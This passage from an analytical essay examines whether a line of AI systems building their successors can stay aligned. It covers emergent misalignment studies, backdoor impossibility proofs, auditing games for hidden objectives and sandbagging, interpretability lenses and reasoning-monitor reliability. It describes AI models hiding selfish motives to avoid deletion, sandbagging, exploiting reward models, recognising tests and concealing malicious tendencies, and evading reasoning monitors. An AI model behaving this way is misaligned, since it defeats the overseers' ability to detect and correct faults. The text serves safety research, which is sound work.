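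The number of checks makes a large difference because developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine attempts in ten produce a dangerous model, that each check misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, and that good models always pass. With two independent checks, a model that passes both has a 45% chance of being dangerous. With six, the chance is below 1%. Like the ten research papers in the previous section, the checks count separately only if they don't share a weakness.

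Researchers can look for such shared weaknesses by deliberately building a misaligned model and trying to get it past every check. Bowman warns that failing to do so is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many possible misaligned models they did not build. He also reports essentially no cases of naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But a fault that every test missed would go unrecorded unless it caused visible harm, which makes this record less reassuring.

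### Whether the next step is like the last

Leike argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They could still read and understand its work because it would be in their own field. He expects that system to come from incremental improvements to existing models, in a transition that "looks pretty continuous", so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. Bowman likewise expects the first AIs that can do research as well as human experts to differ from today's systems in degree rather than in kind.

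Greenblatt and Stastny recommend keeping the decisive step small by handing work over when AIs are only slightly more capable than the work requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts. More capable systems would be harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. The first systems could then help decide whether it was safe to build more capable ones.

These arguments apply until AI systems can do research at about a human level, and not much beyond that. Bowman says both of his main assumptions will probably start to fail once systems reason much better than people, because alignment will become harder and the systems may find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of. He hopes that human-level AI researchers will have found better methods by then. Leike concedes that present models let researchers work "on easy mode", and that automating research could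 make capabilities rise much faster. As AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors, each new system may differ more from the one before, unless developers deliberately slow the process down.

### Going only as fast as confidence allows

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for slowing down, writing that "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." OpenAI published his post on the same weekend as its account of how AI speeds up the company's own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

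Pachocki wants developers to build up *safety cases* step by step as AIs become more capable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he thinks the ability to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

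Under his rule, developers have to slow down if their measurements become less trustworthy, even if the measured error is still shrinking. Pachocki describes something close to this situation. He says GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also says OpenAI can rely less and less on its main way of checking, which is to monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act.

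That method depends on training that rewards only the result, so that a model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Pachocki gives three reasons why the method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, some of which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks researchers may be able to overcome these problems, partly by training monitors that also read a model's internals.

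If development continues on its present path, he expects the steps in capability over the next few years to be at least as large as those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving the work. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He does not say how much confidence those standards should require before a developer takes the next step.

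## Whether alignment has a single degree with a single threshold

The pessimists and their opponents disagree about whether developers can find out how aligned a system is, but both usually write as if alignment could be measured on a single scale. The toy rule also uses a single scale, since it gives each system one error between 0 and 1. A third view is that alignment may not have a single scale, in which case there is no single threshold to measure or predict.

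A system that builds its successor needs honesty to report the faults it finds and deference to let people fix them. It also needs good values, because it will make many choices that nobody checks, and enough care not to add mistakes of its own. People can have some of these qualities without the others. An engineer, for example, can be scrupulously honest and still ignore instructions. If the same is true of AI systems, the edge of the basin is a curve for two qualities and a surface for more, rather than a single point on a scale.

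### Two systems, two components

Suppose alignment consists only of deference and values, and each follows the toy rule with its own threshold, again invented: 0.10 for deference and 0.50 for values. Deference has the lower threshold because people rely on it to repair everything else. The succession corrects itself only if both errors shrink.

| Generation | A: deference | A: values | A: average | B: deference | B: values | B: average |
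|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| First successor | 0.144 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| Second successor | 0.207 | 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.063 |
| Third successor | 0.430 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.015 |

System A's average error starts at about half of system B's. But A is outside the basin because its deference error is just above the threshold and keeps growing, while B is inside despite its much larger error in values.

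Tracking the average error across generations would not give developers much warning. A's average error falls in the first generation, because its values improve faster than its deference declines, and only rises above its starting level at the third successor. Developers who compared each generation with the last, as the incremental argument recommends, would see progress at the first step even though the succession was already failing.

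Giving deference more weight in the average would not solve the problem, because no set of weights scores every system inside the basin better than every system outside it. A system with errors of 0.09 in deference and 0.45 in values is inside, so it should score better than one with errors of 0.11 and 0, which is outside. That requires putting over 95% of the weight on deference. But the first system should also score better than one with errors of 0 and 0.55, which is outside too, and that requires putting less than 53% of the weight on deference.

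Developers could get the right answer from a single number by dividing each error by its threshold and taking the larger result. This gives 1.2 for A, which is outside, and 0.7 for B, which is inside. But they would first need to know the threshold for every component.

Real components would probably also affect each other. An AI that learns what people want by asking them and accepting their answers would correct its values more slowly if it deferred poorly. The amount of error in its values that it could tolerate would then depend on how deferential it was.

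### Thin and thick dimensions

A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* guessed that the basin is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. The commenter imagined an AI that works out values roughly as people do, checking its reasoning against its best current idea of what counts as a mistake. Such an AI could start with many wrong opinions about particular values and gradually discard them. But it would need fairly sound principles for telling a mistake from an improvement, because it would use those principles to correct everything else.

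The commenter was fairly hopeful, arguing that broad principles of reasoning are harder to get wrong than specific values. If so, developers might be likely to get the thin dimension right. The essay's author was less hopeful, and asked how likely people were to be careful enough when, by a generous count, the equivalent of three people worked full-time on the relevant philosophy.

Another commenter doubted that the shape of the basin mattered much for technical work, since developers should aim at the same target either way and a wide basin only lets them miss by more. That is reasonable advice about what to aim for, but developers with limited time for testing would still want to know which errors are least tolerable.

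A wide basin is also of little use if it leads to the wrong goal. Suppose developers want an AI to help people flourish, but training gives it the slightly different goal of making people report that they are satisfied. The AI would correct its mistakes about what satisfies people, and its successors would pursue the goal more skilfully. But it would have no reason to correct the goal itself, and it might resist anyone who tried. A line of successors can therefore keep correcting itself by its own standard while staying just as far from what the developers wanted.

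In reply to the essay's concern that overseers can be wrong about their own values, a defender of Christiano's argument said that every AI in a corrigible succession refers back to the same people, so a misreading would last only if every generation repeated it. This reply applies to systems that are already corrigible, so it makes corrigibility even more important. Another commenter pointed out that the people would change too, partly under the AI's influence, so even a cooperative process might have several possible end points, including some that people today would be right to reject.

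In another exchange about the basin, a participant worried about an AI that is partly aligned, partly selfish, and shrewd enough to hide its selfishness. The participant compared this to a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. A defender of the basin replied that a slightly selfish AI has no reason to make itself more selfish, because it has no more selfish ideal to aim at. The participant answered that an AI would hide its motives if it wanted to survive and expected people who knew them to delete it. The defender agreed that this could happen if the AI was selfish enough to be outside the basin. Such an AI could do well on every component of alignment that tests can measure.

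### Evidence that the components move together

None of this would matter much in practice if the components rose and fell together, because measuring one would be enough. The best-known evidence that they do is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the model seemed to learn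 from the apparent intent behind the code.

Researchers have looked for a common cause inside such models by searching for *directions*, patterns of internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same direction. They could also use this direction to suppress misbehaviour across models. This does not establish that the same parts of each network cause the misbehaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines that question.

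Before any bad training, Nadaf extracted a small group of directions from an ordinary model by comparing its activity under prompts that described the same speaker as reckless or as careful. Blocking these directions throughout bad training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Blocking a random group of the same size made no difference. The results come from one fairly small model, and blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they may represent more than general misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and could also raise or lower misalignment by adjusting single internal features.

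In a succession, one narrow leak could therefore damage several components at once, but the damage might then show up in tests of any of them. Developers could still miss the damage. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it in place for prompts that resembled the bad training.

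Factor analysis tests for a common cause more broadly. Researchers score many models on many behaviours, then look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why the scores vary together. Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. One factor accounted for 60% of the variation, and 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. Petrova and Burden compare this factor to the general factor that psychologists find in tests of human intelligence.

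Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and measured how much each of the 104 training runs worsened eight kinds of misbehaviour. After they removed the average differences between datasets, one factor accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation, far more than it would have if the eight behaviours had varied independently.

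A common factor among today's models need not reflect a single underlying trait. Petrova and Burden suggest that developers may train for many good behaviours at once, so a company that works hard on one also works hard on the others. General ability also explains about half of the factor's variation across the 19 models they could compare. Ability normally rises from one generation to the next, so a summary score might rise with it even if the system's alignment had not otherwise improved.

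### Evidence that they come apart

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reached a different result by analysing 134 models on eight existing safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost uncorrelated with how truthful it was. Stricter models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, so a developer could raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse indiscriminately.

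The number of factors partly depends on which behaviours researchers test, so this result doesn't show that Petrova and Burden were wrong. But in their own data, self-preservation had a correlation of only −0.11 with the general factor, which therefore explains about 1% of the variation in it. The direction of this weak relationship is unclear, because their rubric gives high marks for good behaviour but their discussion treats a high mark as a sign of more self-preservation. With only 24 models, the correlation could also be noise. On either reading, a good general score is almost no help in predicting self-preservation. This matters for succession because Dearnaley argued that self-interest determines part of the basin's edge.

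Deception is a similar exception in the study by Domingues and colleagues. Their second factor consisted mostly of deception, and it could change a lot without a large change in overall scores. In Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, bad training raised the rate of deception by about 12 percentage points on average, from 70%. None of the other seven behaviours rose by more than 7 points.

Domingues and colleagues also compared their measurements with the eight questions that researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment. Of the pairs of trained models that scored the same on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible worsening. Training on incorrect mathematics left the eight-question score at zero but increased deception by 0.31 on the same scale. The team ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so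 chance differences between training runs may explain some of these gaps.

Even a single component of alignment, such as avoiding sycophancy, can have parts that change by different amounts. In the same study, bad training made models more likely to flatter a user's political views, but hardly changed how they responded when a user asked whether they were sure of an answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes other research in which long conversations affected two forms of sycophancy differently.

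*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers damaged a model's alignment and then repaired only one component, honesty. Training on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. The more effective of their two methods for honesty raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of the model's answers were still misaligned. Improving honesty had also reduced other misbehaviour, but the repaired model was still much worse aligned than the original in respects other than honesty.

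A builder's view of itself may also not match its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six narrow kinds of bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned. An AI that wrongly identifies as aligned might be a poor judge of which of its traits its successor should not have.

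### What a summary score could be used for

The evidence fits a partial common factor, in which most kinds of misbehaviour tend to rise together and a few, including deception and perhaps self-preservation, vary more on their own. A summary score is therefore useful for comparing models and for noticing when a training run has gone badly wrong. A poor score is a good reason to stop and investigate, though it would sometimes be a false alarm, as with system B.

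A good score is a much weaker reason to continue. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and 0.65 with deception. If these behave like ordinary correlations, knowing the overall score narrows the range of likely values by about 60% for hallucination but only about 25% for deception. A threshold on the overall score would be safe only if the score closely tracked the components with the least room for error. Nobody has shown this for any AI system, and training a model to raise the score could make the score track those components less closely.

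Developers would therefore need a separate limit for each component that matters, which makes the original problem harder. Suppose they are 90% confident that a system is within its limit on each of four components. If the four judgements are independent, they can be only 66% confident that it is within all four. If a common factor makes the components tend to pass or fail together, the joint figure would be closer to 90%. But the studies so far compare different models, or one model before and after bad training. Developers would also need to know whether the components change together when one AI builds the next before they could tell how much a common factor would help.

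## Whether a model's internals can show how aligned it is

Good behaviour in a test is indirect evidence of alignment, because a system can behave well for the wrong reasons. Developers can also examine the system's internals. If they could read its aims there, the pessimists' premise about internals would be false, and developers could check its deference, honesty and values separately before handoff.

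A developer can print out every number in a neural network, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. If a bank's program rejects loan applicants below a certain income, an inspector can find the line of code that somebody wrote to do this. A language model has no such line, because it consists of *weights*, numbers that determine what text it produces in response to the text it is given. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, so nobody chooses any particular weight. Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, which each contribute to many other behaviours too. When the model processes a prompt, it uses the weights to compute long lists of numbers called *activations*, the last of which determines the next word.

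Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that Pachocki describes such systems as grown rather than designed. OpenAI compares studying them to neuroscience, which can explain some of the brain's mechanisms without explaining how the whole brain produces intelligence.

Partial understanding of a model's internals is often enough to find a fault, but certifying the model takes evidence that no serious fault remains. A clear medical scan is reassuring only if such scans rarely miss the kind of tumour the doctor is looking for. Someone certifying an AI would likewise need to know how often their method misses the kinds of fault the AI might actually have.

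### What the impossibility proofs cover

Some mathematical results seem to rule out certification altogether. One concerns *backdoors*, hidden features that make a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company could build in a backdoor, then tell paying applicants how to guarantee approval with a tiny change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

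They prove that the company could do this to any model. If the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers, it has no practical chance of finding a case where the tampered model differs from the original. The method relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Their result about internals is narrower, covering only two simple kinds of network. For these, the bank could inspect every weight and all the training data and still not detect the backdoor. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. To detect this, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the method extends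 to other popular ways of training.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof assumes a dishonest trainer, so it doesn't apply to developers who train their own network and draw the random numbers themselves. As a remedy, the paper suggests verified training with trustworthy randomness. A backdoor is also harder to hide if the attacker can only tamper with the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the training procedure can learn the trigger from those examples, so can a defender who runs the same procedure on the same number of their own examples. However, the defender must already have labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof covers only reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists.

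The reply that developers train their networks in the open is weaker for later generations, because an AI would then take the place of the outside company. People could still supply the random numbers and check that training followed the agreed procedure. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such checks suit a trainer that provides only computing power. The problem is considerably harder if the trainer also provides the expertise, as an AI that designs its successor would.

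Other arguments start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI. If somebody had a verifier meant to judge any system, an adversary could write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so the verifier would be wrong about that AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system could be safe even though nobody could prove it within the chosen mathematical framework.

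A developer only needs to determine how aligned one AI is, not find a method that works on every possible AI. Any programmer can see that a program that counts to ten will stop, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Melo and colleagues accept this point. A network of fixed size always finishes computing its output, so a developer could in principle check every possible input. This is impractical because even a 40-character input, at eight bits per character, has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues instead propose building systems from parts with proven properties, but developers would then need an exact definition of an aligned output, which nobody has.

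*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a related proof that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. It concedes that particular systems or properties may be easier to check. These theorems therefore rule out a universal test of alignment. They leave open whether developers can check a particular network they trained, but provide no method for doing so.

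### Auditing games

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by playing an *auditing game*. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. The teams had a range of methods, including behavioural tests and interpretability tools, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without these samples failed. Developers normally have their own training data, but in a succession an AI might have chosen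 or written much of it, and there could be far too much for people to read.

Auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where they could not reliably identify which models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming.

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because the players learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. The auditor questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

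The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

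Tools that read internals generally did worse than the best prompting tools, but they sometimes helped a lot. The auditor found one model's planted bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, the auditor succeeded in 8 attempts. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. With each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

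In other cases a tool exposed relevant evidence, but the auditor didn't know how to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the answers the tests expected into its code. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

The larger problem for certification is that every model in this benchmark has a planted fault, so the results can't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. An audit can also count as a success when nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

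Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried training models to report their own faults. They made hundreds of copies of one model, planted a known behaviour in each, and trained a single small add-on that made every copy describe that behaviour when asked. When they attached the add-on to the 56 models, which it had not been trained on, the AI auditor's success rate rose to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool, so the improvement may be very small.

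The add-on also reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about the two sandbagging models from the earlier game, compared with 15.8% of its answers about similar models with other planted faults. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. Developers could measure a model's rate precisely by collecting hundreds of answers, but they would still need to know how much the rate varies among models that don't sandbag. Two sandbagging models are also too few for choosing a threshold.

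Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are a serious weakness. When they attached the add-on to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the add-on's own training and were not real properties of the model. The add-on can also detect behaviours without detecting their cause. On a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, it reported 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with two for the model alone. But it never reported the objective that connected them, which was to score well with the reward model.

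### Planted faults and natural ones

These detection rates all come from faults that researchers planted, and natural faults may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that arises during ordinary training may be more spread out.

An experiment with the add-on supports this concern. For two behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues compared a fault they introduced after training the add-on with the same fault already present in the model during that training. The add-on reported the new faults in 22% and 26% of its answers, but the existing ones in only 8% and 10%. A fault present from the start may look like part of the model's normal behaviour. This is a particular problem for the first system in a succession, because there may be no sound version to compare it with.

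On the other hand, researchers often train a model to hide its planted fault, while a natural fault might not have been hidden by training. Planting can also damage the model in ways that obscure the fault. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 small models with planted behaviours using the logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations partway through a network into words. The tool revealed the planted behaviour more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In another set, planting had taught the models to give one-word answers, so a model asked to explain a decision gave no reason.

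Some methods of planting had the opposite effect and left obvious traces in the activations. Few of the earlier studies that Wang and colleagues list had checked for these side effects.

The success rate on natural faults could therefore be higher or lower than the 58% on planted ones. To measure it directly, researchers would need models whose natural faults they already knew, so the measurement would leave out any faults that nobody had found.

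### What researchers can read in 2026

Other researchers look for signs of what a model is processing but leaving out of its answer. *A global workspace in language models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, summarises one such method. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls it the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, researchers calculate how a pattern of activations affects the chance that the model will output that word, immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand varied prompts to separate the model's general tendency to output a word from the influence of any one context. Applied to a new activation, the lens produces a short list of words, including some that never appear in the model's answer.

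In a model trained to exploit reward models, the lens produced the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". During some alignment tests it produced "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed the activations behind those words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it otherwise concealed. Developers could use this method to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on knowing it is being watched.

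A clean result from the lens is much less informative. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Most of a model's internal features also lie outside the part the lens reads. An unwanted aim might be among those features, or it might appear only in situations nobody has tested.

*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations in whole sentences, which are easier to understand than lists of words but can contain fluent mistakes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test, on 40 conversations, of whether a monitor model could pick out the true description of an activation. The monitor picked it in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was an equally fluent copy of the true description with one, two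 or four claims made false, the monitor picked the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper suggests this is because training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from another, which doesn't require every claim in it to be true. An auditor could therefore learn the right general subject from a description and still be wrong about whether the model intends to help or to deceive.

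Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that has made something up without saying so. All their measures improved early in training, but some auditing results got worse with longer training. Researchers therefore can't assume that training a natural language autoencoder for longer will make it better at auditing.

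Written reasoning is easier to read than activations but, as Pachocki warned, it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra, largely through tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is more about what the model can do than what it tends to do. Astra's alignment scores improved, but the improvement is less reassuring because one of the main ways of checking it became weaker at the same time. OpenAI wants auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning.

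Future designs could make less of the reasoning visible. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read the reasoning at all.

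### How imperfect a meter can be

In an online discussion of corrigibility, one participant accepted that a system would become corrigible and stay so, however many ways it could change, if developers had a "perfect corrigibility-meter" and corrected the system whenever the reading fell. But nobody has such a meter, partly because it would have to measure the motive behind an action. Without one, the participant argued, corrigibility depends on the system monitoring itself, and a single change could weaken both the motive and the monitoring.

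The tools available so far don't measure how aligned a model is. They produce words, descriptions and guesses about particular faults, and nobody knows how to turn these into a numerical error, such as 0.18 or 0.22. They can still be useful as alarms, even if they miss many faults.

Suppose that 10% of newly built systems have a serious hidden fault, that sound systems always pass an audit, and that developers discard every system that fails. If the audit finds 58% of serious faults, as the best prompting tool did with planted faults, 4.5% of the systems that pass will be faulty. If it finds 22%, 8% of them will be. To reduce that share to 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of serious faults.

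Developers have to rely on the audit at every generation in a succession. If each of ten generations independently has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is 65% without audits. An audit that finds 58% of faults reduces this to 37%, and one that finds 91% reduces it to about 10%. The weaker audit is clearly worth running, but it would not justify relying on the whole line of systems.

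False alarms do less damage than missed faults. They waste time and computing power, and they become dangerous mainly when developers get used to ignoring them. A flaw that the audit consistently misses is worse, because repeating the audit in every generation provides no protection against it. Developers could create such a blind spot themselves by training a system to pass the audit.

A meter built for one generation may also not work on the next. Shenoy and colleagues trained their add-on for variants of a particular model, so developers would probably have to build another for a successor with a different underlying model. Readings from the two meters might not be comparable, which would make it hard to tell whether alignment had improved. As AI systems take over more of the research, they would also do more of the work of building meters. Developers could test a new meter by planting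 known faults in the new system and checking whether it detected them, but they would still need to know how closely those faults resembled natural ones.

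## Whether tests at one level of capability predict the next

Without a reliable way to read a system's internals, developers have to judge it mainly by its behaviour in tests. They also need those results to help predict how its more capable successors will behave.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose a system has a fixed probability p of failing on each action, and developers test n independent actions. The chance that every action passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none fail, the developers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The upper limit on p is then about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million.

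A single bad action could matter a lot if it put a serious fault into the next generation. Suppose an AI takes a million actions while building its successor, and developers will accept at most a 1% chance of even one serious failure. The failure rate would have to be below about one in 100 million actions, and developers would need about 300 million trials without a serious failure to show this.

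NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what such limits mean for aircraft and other life-critical systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a program may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, engineers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim is "relatively modest".

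AI developers can run many tests at once, and can feed in inputs faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day in use, but can process ten a second in tests, would take only 1.3 years to test. But testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. That would be a serious obstacle for alignment research, where people may not know the right answer.

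Fixing faults as they are found doesn't reduce the testing enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years because the later bugs cause failures so rarely.

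Engineers sometimes try to avoid this by combining several programs. Suppose three versions vote on each answer, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each version fails independently once in 10,000 hours, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared mistakes make two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system will fail about 300 times as often as its engineers expect, and a year of testing will probably show no joint failures. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Bowman's half-dozen checks could also share mistakes.

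### A threshold that moves

These calculations assume that conditions stay the same, but the threshold may fall as systems become more capable. Suppose the threshold in the toy rule starts at 0.20 and falls by a third each generation, and the first system has an error of 0.15.

| Generation | Threshold | Error | Error ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.75 |
| First successor | 0.133 | 0.113 | 0.84 |
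| Second successor | 0.089 | 0.095 | 1.07 |
| Third successor | 0.059 | 0.101 | 1.71 |
| Fourth successor | 0.040 | 0.173 | 4.39 |
| Fifth successor | 0.026 | 0.761 | 28.9 |

The error shrinks for two generations and then grows. The second successor has the lowest error, but it is also the first system above its own threshold. Developers whose test is accurate to within 0.05 might not see a clear rise until the fifth successor.

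The fraction in the last column gives an earlier warning because it rises from the first step. Each generation squares the fraction and multiplies it by 1.5, since the threshold falls by a third. The fraction shrinks only if it starts below two-thirds, which requires an initial error below 0.133. The first system's error was below 0.20 but not below 0.133, so it was too badly aligned from the beginning. Developers could have worked this out if they had known how fast the threshold would fall, but not from the errors alone.

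A real threshold might fall because a more capable system has new options. A successor that can copy itself to another computer could act on a wish to escape that its predecessor could do little about. Working autonomously for longer would have a similar effect. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of going badly wrong, a task of 100 actions goes wrong about 0.1% of the time, and a task of 10,000 actions nearly 10%. The threshold could also fall because people check less. If reviewers catch 90% of faults at first but only 50% once there is too much work to read, five times as many will get through, even if the AI makes no more of them.

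### How far forecasts have reached

The most modest forecast is of how the same model will behave in heavier use. A prompt can produce a safe answer in one test and still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated each prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, instead of recording a pass or a fail. They then looked at how this probability increases from the riskiest prompt in a hundred to the riskiest in a thousand.

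Jones and colleagues relied on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. It suggests that, for the riskiest prompts, a graph of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts should be close to a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

For requests about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, their forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. They also tested misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, by giving a model up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions. The forecasts' average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the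 misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when developers would most need a forecast.

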